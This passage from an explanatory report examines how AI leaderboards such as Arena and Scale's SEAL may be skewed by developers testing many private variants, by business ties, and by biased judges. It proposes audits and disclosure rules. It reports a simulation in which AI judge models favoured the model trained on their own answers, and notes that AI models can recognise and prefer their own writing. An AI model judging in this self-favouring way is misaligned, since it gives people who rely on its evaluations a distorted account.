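| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

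Bansal and Maini define self-bias as

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

where $a$ is the number of times a judge preferred the model trained on its own answers, and $b$ is the number of times the other judge preferred that same model. For GPT-4o this is (407 − 314)/(407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Claude it is (489 − 396)/(489 + 396), or 10.5%.

The experiment measures only a disagreement between the two judges, which is about 12 percentage points and too large to be chance. It can't show whether one judge favours its own model more strongly than the other does, though the researchers suggest this may be so. The numerator must be 93 for both judges, because each cast 803 votes and every extra vote for A is one fewer for B. The percentages differ only because model B received more votes overall.

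It can't show how much each judge's bias contributed to that disagreement. If a neutral judge had preferred model A 45% of the time, both judges would have been biased by about 6 points. At 39%, Claude would have been unbiased and GPT-4o would have accounted for the whole gap.

Changing the judge lowered model A's Elo score by 44 points and raised model B's by 44, turning a 7-point lead for A into an 81-point lead for B. This 88-point change is more than three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

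The effect would probably be smaller with human raters than in the simulation, where a single AI model wrote every training answer and cast every vote for its company. Scale has thousands of contributors with different habits, and the person who judges an answer will rarely have written the training examples behind it. Developers also mix training data from many sources, which makes one supplier's style less distinct. And AI models can recognise and favour their own writing in a way that people may not.

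But human raters at one company may share a style because they all follow the same written instructions. The simulation also assumed that neither company reused its leaderboard's questions, tasks or answer styles in the data it sold. If a real company did so, even by accident, its clients could gain more than they did in the simulation.

A human version of the experiment would need raters from two data companies and a neutral third group. At the earlier price of $4 a judgement, having each group judge 805 pairs would cost about $9,700 in total. Paying people to write 10,000 answers for each model would cost far more, which may be why Bansal and Maini used AI models instead of people.

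### How NIST and the SAT keep secrets

Truong and colleagues compare SEAL with two older tests that also keep their questions private. In one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that companies can't see. Any company may submit an algorithm, and NIST runs all of them under the same conditions. It often keeps the images secret even after publishing the results.

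NIST's main technical advantage over SEAL is that companies hand over their software. The test images never have to reach a company's servers, so NIST can reuse them without a first-encounter rule. Developers of closed AI models would be reluctant to hand over their weights.

NIST also has no commercial stake in the results. It publishes detailed reports on errors, including differences between demographic groups, and outside researchers and government agencies examine its methods. But its task is easier to score, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and a preference leaderboard has no such fact to check a rater against.

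The SAT, the American college admissions test, relies on different protections. The College Board, which runs it, keeps active questions confidential and supervises exam rooms.

The College Board keeps the questions secret, but it publishes detailed specifications for the test and studies of whether scores predict students' college grades. Outside specialists also check the questions and look for unfair differences between groups. The prediction study that Truong and colleagues cite is the College Board's own, so it isn't fully independent, but it compares the scores with college grades, which the College Board doesn't control.

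An equivalent study of SEAL would test whether the models it ranks highly in law help lawyers produce better work. Truong and colleagues rate SEAL's organisational trust as "moderate" and NIST's as "high". In their case study, they credit SEAL with independence but criticise Scale for being both data supplier and evaluator, and they don't discuss Meta's stake in the company.

### Separation, disclosure and audit

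Bansal and Maini suggest borrowing a rule from finance, where firms put barriers between departments whose interests conflict. At Scale, the people who write or judge leaderboard tasks would not produce training data for any developer on that leaderboard, and the sales staff would not see the tasks. Separate raters would directly address the bias in the simulation. But Scale would have to recruit more specialists, and some might work for the same developers through another data company.

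Even with a barrier inside Scale, Meta would still hold almost half the shares and Wang would still have both jobs. Moving the leaderboards to an independent organisation would remove that conflict of interest, but the new organisation would need funding from someone other than the companies it ranks.

Bansal and Maini's other proposal is a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which evaluators would disclose their ties to developers. Scale's October 2026 list of leaderboards includes Meta among the laboratories whose models it evaluates, but doesn't mention that Meta owns 49% of Scale. Scale could easily add that beside the rankings in one sentence. Publishing the names of all its data customers would be harder, since some contracts are probably confidential.

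Knowing that a developer is a Scale customer doesn't tell a reader how much, if at all, to discount its score. But researchers could use a full list of customers to check whether those companies' models rank higher on Scale's leaderboards than on comparable ones elsewhere. Such a difference wouldn't prove bias, because developers may buy data in the subjects they are trying to improve, but auditors could use it to decide where to look first.

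An auditor could examine the secret material without publishing it. The auditor would need the prompts, the judgements, the raters' other assignments and samples of the data that Scale sold to developers, and could then search for overlap between test tasks and training data. The auditor could also compare the date when each developer first received the prompts with the dates of its later entries, to determine whether Scale still follows the first-encounter rule.

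The auditor could check the raters by asking neutral experts to judge a random sample of stored answers again. For one pair of models, 400 judgements would cost about $1,600 and give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the simulation. Detecting a bias of 1 or 2 points, which could still decide first place, would take nearly 10,000 judgements and cost about $38,000 per pair.

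## Who enforces the rules, and which has Arena adopted?

An outside audit of this kind would need Scale's permission. Arena likewise writes and enforces its own rules and decides what outsiders can see. By October 2026, it had fully adopted one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for in April 2025.

### The five recommendations in October 2026

The researchers called their recommendations urgent and easy to implement, and gave them to Arena before releasing the study. This table compares each recommendation with the policy on Arena's website on 27 October 2026.

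| Recommendation | Status | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban score retraction, including for private variants | Not adopted | A private test can end when "the model provider withdraws it", and results go "privately" to the developer |
| Publish a strict cap on private variants | Not adopted | Developers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted | "We reserve the right to deprecate models" |
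| Sample models fairly | Partly adopted | A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform, with adjustments" |
| List every removed model | Adopted | Retired models "are recorded in a public list" |

The ban on retraction could arguably count as partly adopted, since Arena applies one to public models. But best-of-N selection happens before release.

The "constraints" on private testing are probably loose. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Arena's team told critics it tried to meet every testing request within its capacity. Arena's policy requires a public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone, so up to 80% can include a private variant. In September 2025 LMArena reported more than 2 million votes a month. If 80% of those, or 1.6 million, came from battles with a private variant, Arena could collect 3,000 votes each for more than 500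 variants a month. This is an upper limit because several leaderboards share the votes, but it is far above Meta's 27 variants.

Arena gives three examples of reasons to retire a model: the public can no longer use it, its developer has a newer version, or several companies offer something cheaper and better. The first should remove more proprietary models, since it rarely applies to open-weight models, which people can keep downloading. The third removes weak models, so it may remove more open ones, which tend to score lower. The policy has no rule to balance these effects.

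Arena promised a public list of retired models in its reply to the study, and has now published one. Outsiders can use it to count removals by type of licence and check for the imbalance that Arena hasn't promised to prevent. However, the policy doesn't require Arena to warn the developer or publish a reason. Arena recorded two removals in its changelog between late April and late October 2026, of a Meta model from the coding leaderboard and a preview of a Qwen model from the vision leaderboard, and gave no reason for either. The Qwen preview was probably removed because the finished model joined the vision leaderboard on the same day.

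Sampling has changed the most. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate for all models. LMArena's September 2025 policy still favoured high-scoring models. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 introduced "typically uniform" sampling but allowed adjustments, such as sampling new or leading models more often.

By October, Arena had deleted the example. It may have stopped favouring leading models, or it may only have stopped saying that it does. If 100 public models were in battles, giving each of the top ten twice the other models' chance of selection would raise the ten's combined share of appearances from 10% to 18%.

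Arena's changelog, which ran to 26 October, lists no later steps towards the other recommendations. But it also omits the rewording of the sampling rule, so an outsider could discover that change only by comparing saved copies of the policy.

### What Arena sells, and to whom

Before LMArena had a product to sell, it wrote that it hadn't settled on a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how a model performs with Arena's visitors, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times.

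The service grew quickly. Its annualised revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, was $30 million in December 2025, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. Arena announced in *$100M in eight months* that this figure had passed $100 million.

Investors have put large sums into Arena because of this growth. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when LMArena (2026) reported a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple that of the first round. By June it had raised $250 million in total (The Next Web, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. That valuation is 31 times the revenue rate Arena announced in June, so the investors must expect it to sell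 far more evaluations.

Many buyers of Arena's evaluation service are companies whose models it ranks. A TechCrunch podcast with two of Arena's founders discussed whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with "no preferential treatment", regardless of its commercial interests. It also promised to reserve a sizeable share of sampling for public and open-source models and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. The announcement doesn't mention separate staff for sales and rankings, a public list of customers, or any outside check on these promises.

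Arena has a strong reason not to sell places on the leaderboard, because a rank known to be for sale would be worthless to the buyer. A more realistic danger is that it will choose rules that suit all its large customers. For example, Arena can offer unlimited private testing to everyone on equal terms and still give an advantage to the companies that can build 27 variants.

Guaranteed delivery times create a narrower conflict. Arena decides how often visitors see each model, so it could show a paying developer's model more often to collect enough votes by the deadline. Arena's reweighting should keep the extra battles from biasing the model's score, but the developer would still receive more of the visitors' prompts. The policy doesn't mention payment, so outsiders also can't tell which private tests are part of a paid evaluation.

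### What can an outsider audit?

Arena publishes a fraction of the votes and the code that turns votes into scores. It argues that, as a result, "anyone can audit our leaderboard".

In January 2026 LMArena counted 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published battles, or about three battles for every 1,000 votes. If all the published battles had been text battles, spread evenly over the 427 models on the text leaderboard in November 2026, each model would have about 680 battles and a margin of error of about ±26 points. An auditor could use this data to check that the code works as Arena describes, but not to confirm which model belongs in first place.

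The private tests are missing altogether, so an auditor can't tell how many variants a developer tested, how they scored or when the developer withdrew them. Without the full set of votes, the auditor also can't tell which votes Arena's filters discarded or whether the filters hurt some models more than others.

Arena also keeps sampling logs, which record the models it chose for each battle. These would be the easiest records to release, because they needn't include prompts or visitor information. If 100 public models shared the battles equally, each would appear in 2% of them, or about 2,000 times in 100,000 battles. Chance would rarely move that count by more than 90, so a model that appeared 2,200 times would stand out. Singh and colleagues had only about 5,800 battles from their script, so the expected count was 116, and an auditor couldn't distinguish the same 10% excess from chance.

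### Who could enforce stricter rules?

Arena has the most direct power because it can remove a model from the leaderboard. In the Llama 4 case, it relied on publicity instead, including the statement Willison quoted. The heaviest penalty in its current policy is to remove a model until Arena can test it again. A six-month ban from private testing would deter developers more, but Arena would be punishing a customer.

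Outside auditors can influence Arena only by attracting attention, which has had some effect. Arena published a description of its policy a month after the Cohere researchers first questioned it about their model, and they believe their questions were part of the reason. Arena began planning its list of retired models after they released the full study. But an audit that depends on a rival's staff and a script for collecting battles is hard to repeat every year. For a regular audit, Arena would have to open its private tests, votes and sampling logs to someone who could publish without its approval. An auditor paid by Arena would face the same pressure to please a customer that Arena does.

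Companies that buy AI models could refuse to consider a score unless the developer disclosed how many variants it had tested. A large customer might persuade a developer to disclose this, but a small one would probably have to accept the published rank or run its own test, which needn't be expensive. With 400 blind comparisons on its own prompts, a company could estimate one model's win rate against another to within about 5 percentage points.

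Some experienced users already trust their own tests more than the ranking. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, became suspicious of Arena when a Gemini model that had disappointed him took first place by a wide margin. At about the same time, he found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, though it ranked much lower. One engineer's experience doesn't prove the ranking wrong, but developers would gain less from a high rank if enough buyers shared his doubts.

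Journals and conferences could refuse papers that report an Arena score without disclosing how many variants the developer tested privately. Medical journals set a similar condition in 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. The journals had leverage because drug companies wanted them to publish their trials. AI developers depend much less on journals, because they can announce a model and its rank in a blog post.

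Public authorities could go further because they can demand records that a company won't release voluntarily. They could also treat a misleading rank in an advertisement like any other misleading claim, for example if a company cited a score earned by a version it didn't sell. But a legal duty to disclose achieves little without enforcement, as the US law on clinical trials showed.

The University of California, a public institution, could press Arena for an independent audit as a shareholder, because its investment arm co-led Arena's January 2026 funding round. However, stricter rules might reduce the value of its stake.

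### Why it is hard to be strict alone

A developer that stops testing private variants while its rivals continue will probably fall in the ranking. Suppose two developers are equally good, and each can enter one variant or choose the best of ten. With the figures from the earlier illustration, where variants really differ, choosing the best of ten gains 35 points:

| | Rival enters one | Rival picks the best of ten |
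|---|---|---|
| Developer enters one | Level | 35 points behind |
| Developer picks the best of ten | 35 points ahead | Level |

*Illustration only: average difference in Arena scores at launch.*

The developer does better by testing ten variants, whatever its rival does. If both test ten, neither gains an advantage. But a developer that stopped alone would lose more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026, and new votes would recover only the part of that loss due to luck.

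Singh and colleagues also found that developers with more public models and more battles tended to have higher top scores. This doesn't prove that exposure raises scores, because the companies that release the most models can also afford to build better ones. But the correlation gives developers little reason to enter fewer models.

Developers could agree to test no more than three variants each. This would be hard to enforce, because only Arena knows how many variants a company has entered, and a company that secretly tested ten would gain from everyone else's restraint. The members would need Arena to publish the numbers. Singh and colleagues address their recommendations to Arena, which can bind every developer at once. If Arena imposed a cap, the two developers in the table would stay level, and both would save the cost of the extra variants.

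A strict leaderboard can also rank a released model without its developer's consent. The operator can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. A margin of ±10 points requires 4,600 votes. At 2 cents an answer, the model's answers would cost $92 if every battle ended in a vote, and $1,840 if only one in 20 did.

However, the operator could lose the private tests, because developers can take those elsewhere. Sacra describes a smaller rival, Design Arena, which earns most of its revenue by selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees, so a competitor can evidently attract a large audience without much staff. Arena claims more than 10 million users, though the two companies may count them differently.

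Scale's experience is weaker evidence that strict rules drive entrants away from a leaderboard. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Scale's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, would rank models separately by region, profession and age group, using voters from more than 100 countries. Showdown may since have lapsed, but Scale's ties to Meta and its loss of customers could explain that just as well as its rules.

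If Arena published every private score, a developer that objected could buy similar feedback from Design Arena and return to Arena only at launch.
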